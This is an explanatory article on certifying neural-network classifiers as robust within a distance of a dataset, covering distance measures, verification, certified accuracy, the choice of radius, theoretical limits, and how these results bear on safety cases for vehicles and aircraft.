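# Certifying that a model is robust within a given distance of a dataset, and using the result in safety cases

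## Classifiers, small input changes, and two meanings of certification

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right output when its input changes slightly. Such a change is called a perturbation, whether it is accidental, such as noise in a camera sensor, or made deliberately to cause an error. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built tools that can guarantee, for a particular model and a single input, that no perturbation up to a stated size will change the output. Running such a tool over a whole dataset produces a result of the form "robust within distance X of dataset D". People who have to show that a learned component in a car or an aircraft is safe would like to use such results as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the tool checked.

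### What a classifier computes

Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual teaching example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. From that list the classifier computes ten scores, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a language for specifying properties that a neural network should have, sets up the problem in this way. Mathematically, the classifier is a function f from lists of n numbers to k classes, with n = 784 and k = 10 here. A colour photograph works the same way with a much larger n.

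A neural network computes scores from pixels using a large number of adjustable quantities, its weights, whose values are found by training rather than set by hand. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes the standard procedure, supervised learning. Developers collect many inputs xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ, which together form the training data. They choose a loss function ℓ that measures how far the model's output f(xᵢ) is from the label, then search for the weights that minimise the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the training data. A model can do well on these examples by nearly memorising them, so developers set aside other labelled examples, the test data, and count how many the trained model gets right.

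Test accuracy is a good estimate of how often a model will be right on new inputs if those inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If a model gets 98% of 10,000 test images right, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. Mądry and Kolter object in *Adversarial Robustness* that in reality new inputs do not come from the same distribution. Even when they do, test accuracy is an average over the inputs that tend to occur, so it gives almost no information about an input that is very close to a test image but would hardly ever occur by chance.

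### A panda with the smallest bit changed

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They changed each number in the image by at most 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the altered picture looks the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

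An input like this is an adversarial example, which the model gets wrong even though it lies within a small distance of an input that the model handles correctly. The error is puzzling because the two inputs are so close. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which also uses a panda, concedes that a wrong answer might sound trivial if the altered picture did not resemble the original.

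Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and colleagues found the effect independently the same year. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a way to produce such inputs with little computation and proposed an explanation for why they exist.

The theory can be illustrated with a score that is a weighted sum of n pixels. If every pixel with a positive weight is raised by a small amount ε, and every pixel with a negative weight is lowered by ε, each change increases the score. The total increase is ε × a × n, where a is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.007 and a = 0.1, the score rises by about 0.5 for an MNIST image and by 105 for a picture made of 150,000 numbers, although each pixel changes by the same amount in both. Neural networks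 are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, with the slope of the training loss at each pixel used in place of its weight.

It is still unclear whether that is the whole explanation. Anderson and colleagues list several others, including that networks are more vulnerable when they memorise more of their training data. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which covers newer models that take both images and text, mentions the suspicion that networks rely on superficial statistical correlations.

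High test accuracy does not show that a classifier can withstand small input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted the pixels by 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. (A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.) Larger networks fail under much smaller changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers of small colour images by how well they withstand attacks that may shift each colour value by up to 8/255. In April 2026, its entry for an ordinarily trained model showed 94.78% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0.0% under attack. The top-ranked model was slightly less accurate on unaltered images, at 93.68%, but had 73.71% accuracy under attack.

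### Putting a number on "slightly different"

Two measures of distance between inputs are in common use. The l-infinity distance is the largest change in any single coordinate:

‖x − x′‖∞ = max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖x − x′‖₂ = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

In an image of four pixels with values 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40, raising every pixel by 0.01 moves the image by 0.01 in l-infinity and by √(4 × 0.0001) = 0.02 in l2. Raising only the first pixel by 0.02 moves the image by 0.02 in both measures. The two measures can differ more on larger images. On an MNIST image, changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 and changing one pixel by 0.28 both have an l2 size of 0.28, but the one-pixel change is 28 times as large in l-infinity.

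Both measures go back to the first papers. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the misclassified image at the smallest l2 distance from the original. Goodfellow and colleagues instead bounded the l-infinity distance, reasoning that sensors and file formats discard differences below a certain precision, so such differences should not change a classifier's output.

Given a distance measure and a radius, meaning the largest perturbation under consideration, all the inputs within that radius of an image form a region called a ball. This term applies even for l-infinity, where the region is shaped like a cube.

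### Testing and verification

There are two ways to find out how a classifier behaves inside such a region: testing, which means running the model on some of the inputs, and verification, which means establishing something about all of them at once.

The difference matters because testing a sample of nearby inputs can badly misrepresent a network's robustness, as an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows. They trained a small network on MNIST to a test error of 1.64%, then used optimisation to find perturbations that made it misclassify every training image. These perturbations had an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel. When they instead added random noise of size 0.1 per pixel to the same images, the network's error rate was 0%. In l2 distance, the noise moved each image by about 2.8, compared with an average of about 1.6 for the perturbations. An engineer who tested the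 network only with this noise would have found no errors, even though smaller changes could make it misclassify every image. Szegedy and colleagues attribute this to adversarial examples lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

An attack deliberately searches for failures, using the model's own gradients or repeated queries to move an input towards an error. Attacks are far stronger tests than noise, but they are still tests. Finding one adversarial example inside the region refutes the claim that there are none, but a failed attack leaves open whether the region is clean or the search was poor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US standards institute NIST, notes that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak evaluations, only for stronger attacks to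 break them. In a mild example from RobustBench, a model from 2021 withstood the leaderboard's standard set of attacks on 71.28% of images, but on only 64.20% when evaluators added attacks built against a related model.

Testing every nearby input is not feasible. Within an l-infinity radius of 0.005 around one MNIST image, each of the 784 pixels in an 8-bit file can stay the same or move one step up or down. That gives as many as 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures, a number with 375 digits. If pixels can take any real value, the number of pictures is infinite.

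Verification gets around this by reasoning about the network's arithmetic. An engineer uses Vehicle's language to state that, *for all* perturbations of at most 0.005 per pixel, the correct digit scores higher than every other digit. A separate program, the verifier, then tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample. In the tutorial, the verifier proves the statement for both images it is given, using nine queries each, which matches the nine wrong digits that could have outscored the right one. The proof covers every picture in the ball, including those no tester would have tried, but none outside it.

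Proofs of this kind require a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the size of the network. Other methods provide a weaker guarantee, which holds with a stated high probability, by running the model many times on noisy copies of the input. Because this guarantee still covers the whole region, researchers group these methods with proofs rather than with attacks.

### Certificates and approvals

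Machine-learning researchers call a mathematical or statistical guarantee about a region a "certificate", and the process of obtaining one "certification". Engineers and lawyers were already using both words differently. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses the traditional definition, in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. The European Union's basic law on civil aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), gives a similar but more formal definition. It defines certification as recognition, based on an appropriate assessment, that a product, person or organisation complies with the rules, and a certificate as the document that attests to this. To get a type certificate for a new aircraft design, the applicant must show that the design meets the applicable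 requirements and has no feature that makes it unsafe to operate.

A developer can compute a certificate about a model without involving a third party or any requirements, even if the model is unfit for use. Calling this guarantee a *certificate* and the authority's decision an *approval* helps distinguish them, although the aviation regulation uses the two words almost interchangeably.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that the overlap in meaning is harmful because "certified" suggests more security than the mathematics guarantees. They point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that receives a different class, but does not establish that the class is right. A classifier that gave the same answer to every input would be certified everywhere but worthless. An adversarial example can also be certified if the inputs around it all receive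 the same wrong label.

Their main concern is deployed systems, where nobody knows the true label of an incoming image. The objection is weaker around a labelled dataset, where one can check that a prediction is right before asking how far from the input it holds. It applies fully in ordinary use, when the model receives inputs from outside the dataset.

Learned software is hard to approve under older standards, which assume that people wrote the program's rules. The aviation software standard DO-178C, for instance, requires tests that exercise the conditions behind each decision in the code. Tambon and colleagues explain that this approach fits learned software badly because the behaviour comes from the training data, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. This difficulty is part of the appeal of robustness results, which are among the few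 precise, checkable statements anyone can make about what a trained network will do.

In many safety-critical industries, such statements would reach an authority as part of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Where a system needs outside approval, the safety case contains the evidence that the project submits to the regulator.

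Suppose a safety case correctly states that a classifier is robust within distance X of dataset D. What can the engineer who wrote the case, or the regulator who has to decide on it, justifiably conclude from this about the system in use?

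## What "robust within distance X of dataset D" says

What anyone can conclude from the claim depends on what exactly it asserts. For a classifier f, a dataset D, a distance measure d and a radius X, the claim in full is:

for every x in D and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ X: f(x′) = y(x)

Here y(x) is the correct label of x. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) calls the condition on a single x "classification robustness".

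The claim covers every x in D and every x′ within distance X of x, so it is false if the model misclassifies a single such x′. Since x′ may equal x, a model with even one error on D fails at every radius, including zero. Few real classifiers pass on a large dataset, so most published results give the fraction of D for which the condition holds.

The claim also assumes that an altered input keeps the label of the point it came from. Casadio and colleagues note that this can fail for "uncertain" images, where a small change should ideally change the class. If a handwritten 4 has a nearly closed top, darkening a few pixels may turn it into a 9, and a model that then correctly answers 9 violates the claim.

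### Small balls with gaps between them

The claim covers only the balls of radius X around each point of D. On MNIST with X = 0.03 in l-infinity, each pixel can vary over an interval of at most 0.06, so one ball fills at most 0.06⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁹⁵⁸, of the space of possible images. If D is all 60,000 MNIST training images, the balls together fill at most about 10⁻⁹⁵³ of the space.

That comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all possible images are meaningless static. But a newly written 3 will almost always lie outside every ball too. Two people who write a 3 never ink exactly the same pixels, and one pixel that is black in one image and white in the other puts the images about 1 apart in l-infinity, more than thirty times the radius. Whether robustness around D is still evidence about a new 3 is a statistical question that can't be answered from the claim alone.

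In *Verification of the learned model*, practical guidance for safety-critical systems, Grese and Pasareanu describe DeepSafe, a technique that groups nearby points of D that share a label and then verifies a ball around the centre of each group. They expect these balls to be larger than the ones around single points, but there are still gaps between them.

D may be the training data, held-out data or a set built for the purpose, and the choice is sometimes made for convenience. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes checking a drone's control network around each of its training points, which was necessary because of the verifier's limitations. The network does not sort inputs into classes, so the property checked was that its output should not change by more than a set amount.

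### Correct or merely stable

Many papers use a weaker condition, stability, which requires f(x′) = f(x) and so compares the model's answer at x′ with its own answer at x instead of the correct label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness this way. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) formally separates the two conditions. The first requires the model to give every input in the ball a label j named in advance, which is the full claim when j = y(x). The second, stability, requires only that the model give all of them the same label.

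A classifier that always outputs "7" is stable everywhere, but on a test set with equal numbers of each digit it meets the correct-label condition at only 10% of the points. If D contains only 7s, however, the full claim is true of this useless classifier for any X. A result is therefore of little use unless D includes every class that the model has to tell apart.

Suppose that a good model reads a 4 as a 9, and a verifier proves that no change to the image of up to 0.05 alters the answer. The image satisfies the stability condition but fails the full claim. The large radius is a drawback here, because sensor noise of that size cannot correct the error.

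The difference can be large in published figures. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define robustness as stability. They trained networks to detect frost in images of the Martian surface and stopped at about 84% accuracy, so the networks could misclassify up to about 16% of the images and those images could still count as robust. The difference hardly matters for their MNIST networks, which have accuracy above 99%.

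Stability may be the better target during development. Casadio and colleagues prefer to train against the model's current output, because a penalty based on the true label mixes accuracy with robustness, and a developer may want to control them separately. A safety argument needs the model to be both accurate and robust at the same point, so it needs the correct-label version.

Sometimes a weaker condition is enough because only certain errors are dangerous. Grese and Pasareanu give the example of a model that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. A verifier can check that the model never predicts "slow" for an input near a "fast" example, while allowing "medium". They call this targeted robustness.

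### Certified accuracy and its curve

*Certified accuracy* at X is the share of D that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a guarantee that it will keep doing so within X. Take a dataset of five points with certified radii of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, where the model gets the first point wrong. At X = 0.03, three of the five points qualify, so certified accuracy is 60%. Repeating the count at other radii gives the whole curve:

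| X | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 80% |
| above 0.01, up to 0.03 | 60% |
| above 0.03, up to 0.05 | 40% |
| above 0.05, up to 0.08 | 20% |
| above 0.08 | 0% |

The mean radius is 0.034, which is also the area under the curve (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.2). Someone who sees only the mean could easily think the model is robust within 0.03 of all five points, but two of them have no such guarantee.

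The claim that *all* points are robust within 0.03 is false because one point is misclassified. The point with radius 0.01 does not refute the claim, because a certified radius is usually a lower bound on the true one. This point may withstand changes of 0.03 that the method could not prove harmless. The true share of points robust within 0.03 is therefore either 60% or 80%, unless the radii are exact, in which case it is 60%.

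The same five points can produce other percentages. Some authors exclude misclassified points, which gives three out of four, or 75%, and raises the mean radius to 0.0425. Someone who counts every point whose predicted label is stable, whether right or wrong, can report 80% if the misclassified point keeps its wrong label out to 0.10. Any of these percentages could be called "robustness at 0.03".

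### The distribution of critical radii

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, argue that the share of inputs proved robust at one fixed X hides too much, and that the person choosing X often doesn't know enough to choose it. They instead use each input's critical radius, the largest perturbation under which the model provably keeps the right answer. They estimated it for 12 MNIST networks, using the images each network classified correctly among the first 100 training images and first 100 test images. The candidate radii ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proved an image robust at 0.003 and found a counterexample at 0.005, they recorded 0.003.

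The height of the curve at X is the share of images whose critical radius is at least X, so the distribution of critical radii gives this share for every X. A network that looks better at one X can be worse at a larger one. At 0.012, a radius that many papers use, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

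For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. Its mean is higher than its median, so the mean radius overstates how robust the typical image is.

Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between training and test images, and suggest that the distribution on training data is enough to judge a network's overall robustness. That conclusion seems too strong. With about 100 images in each group, their statistical test detects a difference only if the two curves are at least about 19 percentage points apart somewhere, so it would miss smaller gaps that could easily matter for safety.

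Even a full curve averages over classes, so a traffic-sign classifier could have a good overall curve and a poor one for stop signs. In separate work on MNIST, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions differed significantly between classes in most cases.

### Worst case and average case

The claim is a worst-case statement because it covers every x′ in the ball. An average-case version would require the model to be right only for most x′ in the ball, under some probability distribution. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed a property of this kind, probabilistic robustness, as an explicitly non-adversarial alternative.

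Casadio and colleagues define three measures that distinguish these ideas: the share of D for which the property holds throughout the ball, the share for which a given attack finds no violation, and the average share of random perturbations that cause no violation. In their experiments, these measures could differ widely. For a network trained in the ordinary way on small pictures of clothing, a verifier could prove the correct-label condition for 1.5% of test images, while random perturbations satisfied an even stricter condition more than 98% of the time.

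For accidental noise, the average may still be the more relevant number, provided the random perturbations resemble the noise the sensor produces. Perturbations sampled uniformly from a ball rarely do. If someone may be choosing the perturbation, the average gives almost no protection.

### Statements about the whole input space

The claim about D is a *local* robustness statement because it concerns the neighbourhoods of given points, whereas *global* robustness concerns all possible inputs. The obvious definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within X of each other to get the same class. A classifier that gives every input the same class meets this definition, but *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) points out that no non-trivial classifier can. If you change an image that the model calls a 3 into one that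 it calls an 8, in steps smaller than X, the class has to change between two neighbouring images. Wurm constructs an exception, in which two classes tie for the highest score throughout a strip between their regions, but does not expect ordinary training to produce one.

Athavale and colleagues avoid this by requiring two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold on both. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a small change to an image moves the model's answer from dog at 95% confidence to cat at 60%. This does not count as a violation, because a system could reject the second answer or pass it to a person. It would have counted under an earlier definition, which required only one of the two answers to be confident.

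Global statements are much harder to verify because the verifier has to reason about two unknown inputs at once. The previous method for confidence-based global robustness could handle 15 neurons. Athavale and colleagues' method handles networks with 500 neurons in a layer, or with six layers of 50, but these are still small. Most of the input space is also of no interest, and Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner warn in *VeriFlow* that a naive check of the whole space also tests the network on meaningless inputs.

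The worst or average result from checking every point in a dataset is only an estimate of global robustness, because the dataset cannot contain all possible inputs (Wang, Huang and Zhu, *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*). Wang, Huang and Zhu instead bound how much a network's output values can change, anywhere in a stated input domain, when the input changes slightly. For an MNIST network with 5,824 hidden neurons, this took 3.5 hours and gave bounds about three times as large as the biggest change an attack found.

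They also applied the method to a simulated cruise control, in which a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. Changing each pixel by at most 2/255 could shift the estimate by no more than 0.0568 anywhere in the domain. They added 0.0730, the network's largest error on unaltered images in the dataset. The total of 0.1298 was within the 0.14 that the controller could tolerate, so they concluded that the system was safe under such perturbations. However, the 0.0730 error was measured only on the dataset, so the conclusion depends on how well the dataset represents the images the camera will capture.

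A Lipschitz property is another kind of global statement. A network's scores are Lipschitz with constant L if changing the input by some distance never changes the scores by more than L times that distance. Brau and colleagues use this property to derive a certified radius for any input, which in l2 distance is the gap between the two highest scores divided by (√2 × L). With L = 1, a gap of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.07. The formula also works for inputs outside D, but the radius shrinks to zero as the input approaches a boundary between classes, so a Lipschitz constant alone does not establish robustness within any fixed X or show that any of the network's answers are right.

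Researchers also use local versions. One applies the Lipschitz condition only to changes from a given x, and another requires only that the scores around x move by no more than a fixed amount. Neither is equivalent to the claim that the class stays the same. Casadio and colleagues trained one clothing classifier with a penalty for violating the local Lipschitz condition. The verifier proved the fixed limit on scores for 100% of test images, the correct class for 34%, and the local Lipschitz condition for none.

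### New conditions and tampered training data

Accuracy under distribution shift is the share of correct answers on inputs collected under different conditions, such as with another camera or in another season. It is an average over a new dataset, which usually lies far outside the balls around the old one because fog, for example, changes most pixels by much more than a typical X. Certified robustness and accuracy under shift do not imply each other. A model with perfect certified accuracy on clear-weather images may fail in fog, and a model that is accurate in fog may have an adversarial example within 0.01 of every test image.

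Poisoning is an attack on the training data, whereas the robustness claim applies to an already trained model f and covers only changes to its input. A guarantee against poisoning has to cover changes to the training set. It must establish that for every training set S′ that differs from the original S in at most k examples, the model trained on S′ gives x the label y(x). A model can satisfy one guarantee and violate the other. For instance, an attacker might poison the data so that the model misreads any road sign with a certain sticker on it. The sticker changes some pixels by far more than a small l-infinity radius allows, so the compromised model could still have excellent certified accuracy around clean images. If the attacker has also changed labels in D, the verifier will count the planted wrong answers as correct.

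### What a complete report states

There are so many versions of this claim that "robust at 0.01" on its own is almost meaningless. A report also has to identify the exact model, because retraining can change the result substantially. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The networks' test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of the 100 test images with a proof of robustness at X = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Each network's proofs remain valid for that network but do not carry over to a retrained version.

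Picking the best of several seeds does not reliably help either. Le and Cao split the images into two halves and compared how well each network did on both. The correlation was above 0.96 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images.

The certification method matters because some certificates hold only with a stated probability. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) obtains larger certified radii by accepting answers that hold with at least 99% confidence. If that figure applies to each point separately, up to ten certificates in 1,000 could be wrong on average, so a report should state whether the confidence is per point or for the whole dataset. Uncertainty about inputs beyond D needs a separate interval.

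*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three possible results from a verifier: proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. Inconclusive results can be very common. Bosman and colleagues tested a network that classifies small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per query, and could not resolve any query for 62% of the test images they tried.

The table lists what a report should contain, with invented entries as an example.

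| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights and any input processing | Release 2.3, with a checksum of the weights file |
| D | Source, size and how the points were chosen | 1,000 held-out images, drawn at random |
| Labels | Where they come from, and whether the result concerns correctness or stability | Two human annotators; correctness |
| Distance | The measure and the scale of the inputs | l-infinity, pixels from 0 to 1 |
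| X | The radius, and preferably the whole curve | 0.01, with a curve from 0 to 0.05 |
| Fraction | The share that qualifies, and of what total | 871 of all 1,000 images (87.1%) |
| Method | The tool, its version and its time limit | A named complete verifier, five minutes per image |
| Confidence | The chance that a certificate is wrong, per point or overall | Not applicable, since the proofs are deterministic |
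| Unresolved cases | Their number, separate from the known failures | 35 unresolved; 62 with a counterexample; 32 misclassified |

These entries imply that between 87.1% and 90.6% of the images in D are robust, depending on how many of the 35 unresolved images are. Excluding the unresolved and misclassified images from the total would have raised the reported figure to 93.4%.

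## Choosing the distance measure and the radius

A radius means nothing without its distance measure and the scale of the inputs, because the same number can describe regions of very different sizes. Brau and colleagues point out that anyone who claims robustness has to define "small".

Take CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 lets every number move by eight steps of an 8-bit file. If they all do, the l2 distance is

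√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

For pictures made up of 3072 numbers, the largest l-infinity ball that fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.5 has radius 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. The l2 ball also includes pictures in which one number changes by 0.5, half of the full range, which is far outside an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. So a guarantee at l2 radius 0.5 and a guarantee at l-infinity radius 8/255 do not imply each other.

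Published figures are easy to misread if the distance measure is overlooked. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 41.78% at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and 69.05% at an l2 radius of 36/255. Because the measures differ, these figures don't show that accuracy rises with the radius. The l2 radius allows at most 36² = 1,296 of an image's 3,072 numbers to change by one step of 1/255 each, while the l-infinity radius allows all of them to change by eight steps.

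Converting a robustness certificate from one distance measure to another is valid but conservative. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used randomised smoothing, a statistical method that certifies l2 radii, to certify 68.2% of the CIFAR-10 test set at an l2 radius of 0.435. That l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255, so the same 68.2% is also certified at that l-infinity radius. The true l-infinity figure may well be higher, since the l2 ball also contains many images outside the l-infinity ball.

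The scale of the inputs matters as much as the distance measure. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.03 is between seven and eight steps of an 8-bit image. If they range from 0 to 255, the same radius is less than one step, so the guarantee covers no 8-bit image except the original. Many developers standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.03 on the standardised inputs is 0.0075 on the original scale.

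The problem is worse when inputs have different units. Suppose a network takes a distance of 0 to 200 metres and a speed of 0 to 50 metres per second, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.01 then allows changes of up to 2 metres in distance and 0.5 metres per second in speed, whether or not the sensors' errors have those proportions.

### How large X needs to be

The radius X should be at least as large as the perturbations the system will meet. Suppose a camera adds barely visible, independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 3,072 numbers in an image. The l2 size of the noise is almost always close to 0.01 × √3072 = 0.55, and the largest change to any single number is typically about 0.037. A guarantee at l2 radius 0.5 or at l-infinity radius 8/255 (0.031) therefore covers almost none of this noise. The model may still handle the noise well, but neither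 guarantee would show it.

Researchers have no common radius that an engineer could adopt. The rules of the field's annual competition for verification tools let every test case have its own radius, even for the same network, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### When differently labelled points are close together

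The radius X also has a maximum, because no classifier can be robust at two points with different labels that lie within 2X of each other. For example, if two points in D with different labels are 0.1 apart, the point halfway between them is 0.05 from each. At X = 0.05 or more, the robustness claim would require the model to give that halfway point both labels.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if inputs of different classes always lie more than 2X apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust within distance X. That classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible example. Any x′ within X of an example x is at most X from x's class and more than X from every other class, so the classifier labels x′ correctly. Nobody can build this classifier, because it needs every possible example of each class, so the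 result shows only that the data do not rule out perfect robustness.

They then measured the smallest l-infinity distance between training images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs from a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a big photograph collection.

| Dataset | Radius commonly used | Smallest gap between classes | Half the gap |
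|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual radii are all below half the gap, so Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy that robust models lose to current training methods rather than the data. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples, including an image that appears twice with different labels. With that pair in D, no classifier could satisfy the full claim at any radius, even zero. An engineer should look for such pairs before running a verifier, because the check needs only the data.

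The gap between classes in a sample can be larger than the true gap, and more data can only shrink it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that standard image datasets are quite clean, with few dogs that look like cats. Other data can be much messier. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) checked 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. In the worst of these, removing enough points to separate the classes left only 68% of them.

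Half the gap between classes is also a poor guide to what training can achieve. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) derived a radius from class separation, then trained classifiers with perturbations of various sizes. Overall accuracy was best when the training radius was less than a fifth of the derived radius on CIFAR-10, and about twice the derived radius on a two-dimensional dataset.

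### A ceiling on certified accuracy

If classes touch, certified accuracy can't reach 100%, even when ordinary accuracy can. Suppose the input is a single measurement, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2. A threshold at 1 classifies everything correctly. But at a radius of X = 0.1, the points between 0.9 and 1.1 are too close to the threshold to be robust, so at most 90% of inputs can be classified both correctly and robustly. Moving the threshold only shifts the loss from one class to the other.

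Real classes may also overlap, so that the same input could belong to either. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on such data is called the Bayes error:

Bayes error = average over inputs x of (1 − probability of the most likely class given x)

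An input that is a cat 70% of the time contributes 0.3 to the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun argue that robustness increases this error because it spreads each example's label over a ball, which blurs the classes into each other. On one two-dimensional dataset with X = 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%. On another, it rose only from 8.54% to 9.24%. The ceiling on certified accuracy for this second dataset was 85.72%, lower than the Bayes error alone would suggest, because points near a boundary also fail. A network trained for certification reached 84.24%.

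Zhang and Sun estimate a ceiling of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. This is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes, which is more than 13 times the 4/255 that robustness at this radius requires. If that gap held for all images of these classes, the ceiling would be 100%. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, so some uncertainty is inevitable, and that human annotators did not agree on a single label for over a third of CIFAR-10 inputs.

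Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the right label. The classes in these samples overlap if the right label for a blurry picture is what people would say it shows, but not if it is whatever the dataset records. For a safety argument, using people's judgment seems better, because a real object in front of a camera has no recorded label.

The 67.49% ceiling looks too low on either reading. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% in 2019, slightly above it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, built a classifier from an image-generating model and certified 70.7% of 512 CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 0.5, which also covers l-infinity changes of 2/255. The sampling errors are about 0.5 and 2 percentage points, so neither result is decisive alone. But Zhang and Sun had to estimate how the images of each class are distributed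 from a limited sample, which is very difficult with 3,072 numbers per image. A developer should not use their ceiling to excuse a low score.

Robust accuracy is still limited when a model only needs to be right on most of the ball, rather than all of it. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives this limit, which is less strict because it corresponds to the worst-case limit for a much smaller ball.

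### Stable when the answer should change

A radius X below half the gap can still be too large, because a dataset rarely contains the closest picture that a person would label differently. A single very different pixel is also enough to create a large l-infinity gap. The formal claim gives the whole ball the label of x, so a model can satisfy it by answering "3" for a nearby picture that everyone reads as a 5.

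Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues produced such pictures for MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their program took a test image, searched for the closest training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it without exceeding the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

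| l-infinity radius | Program's changes that succeeded | Hand-made changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

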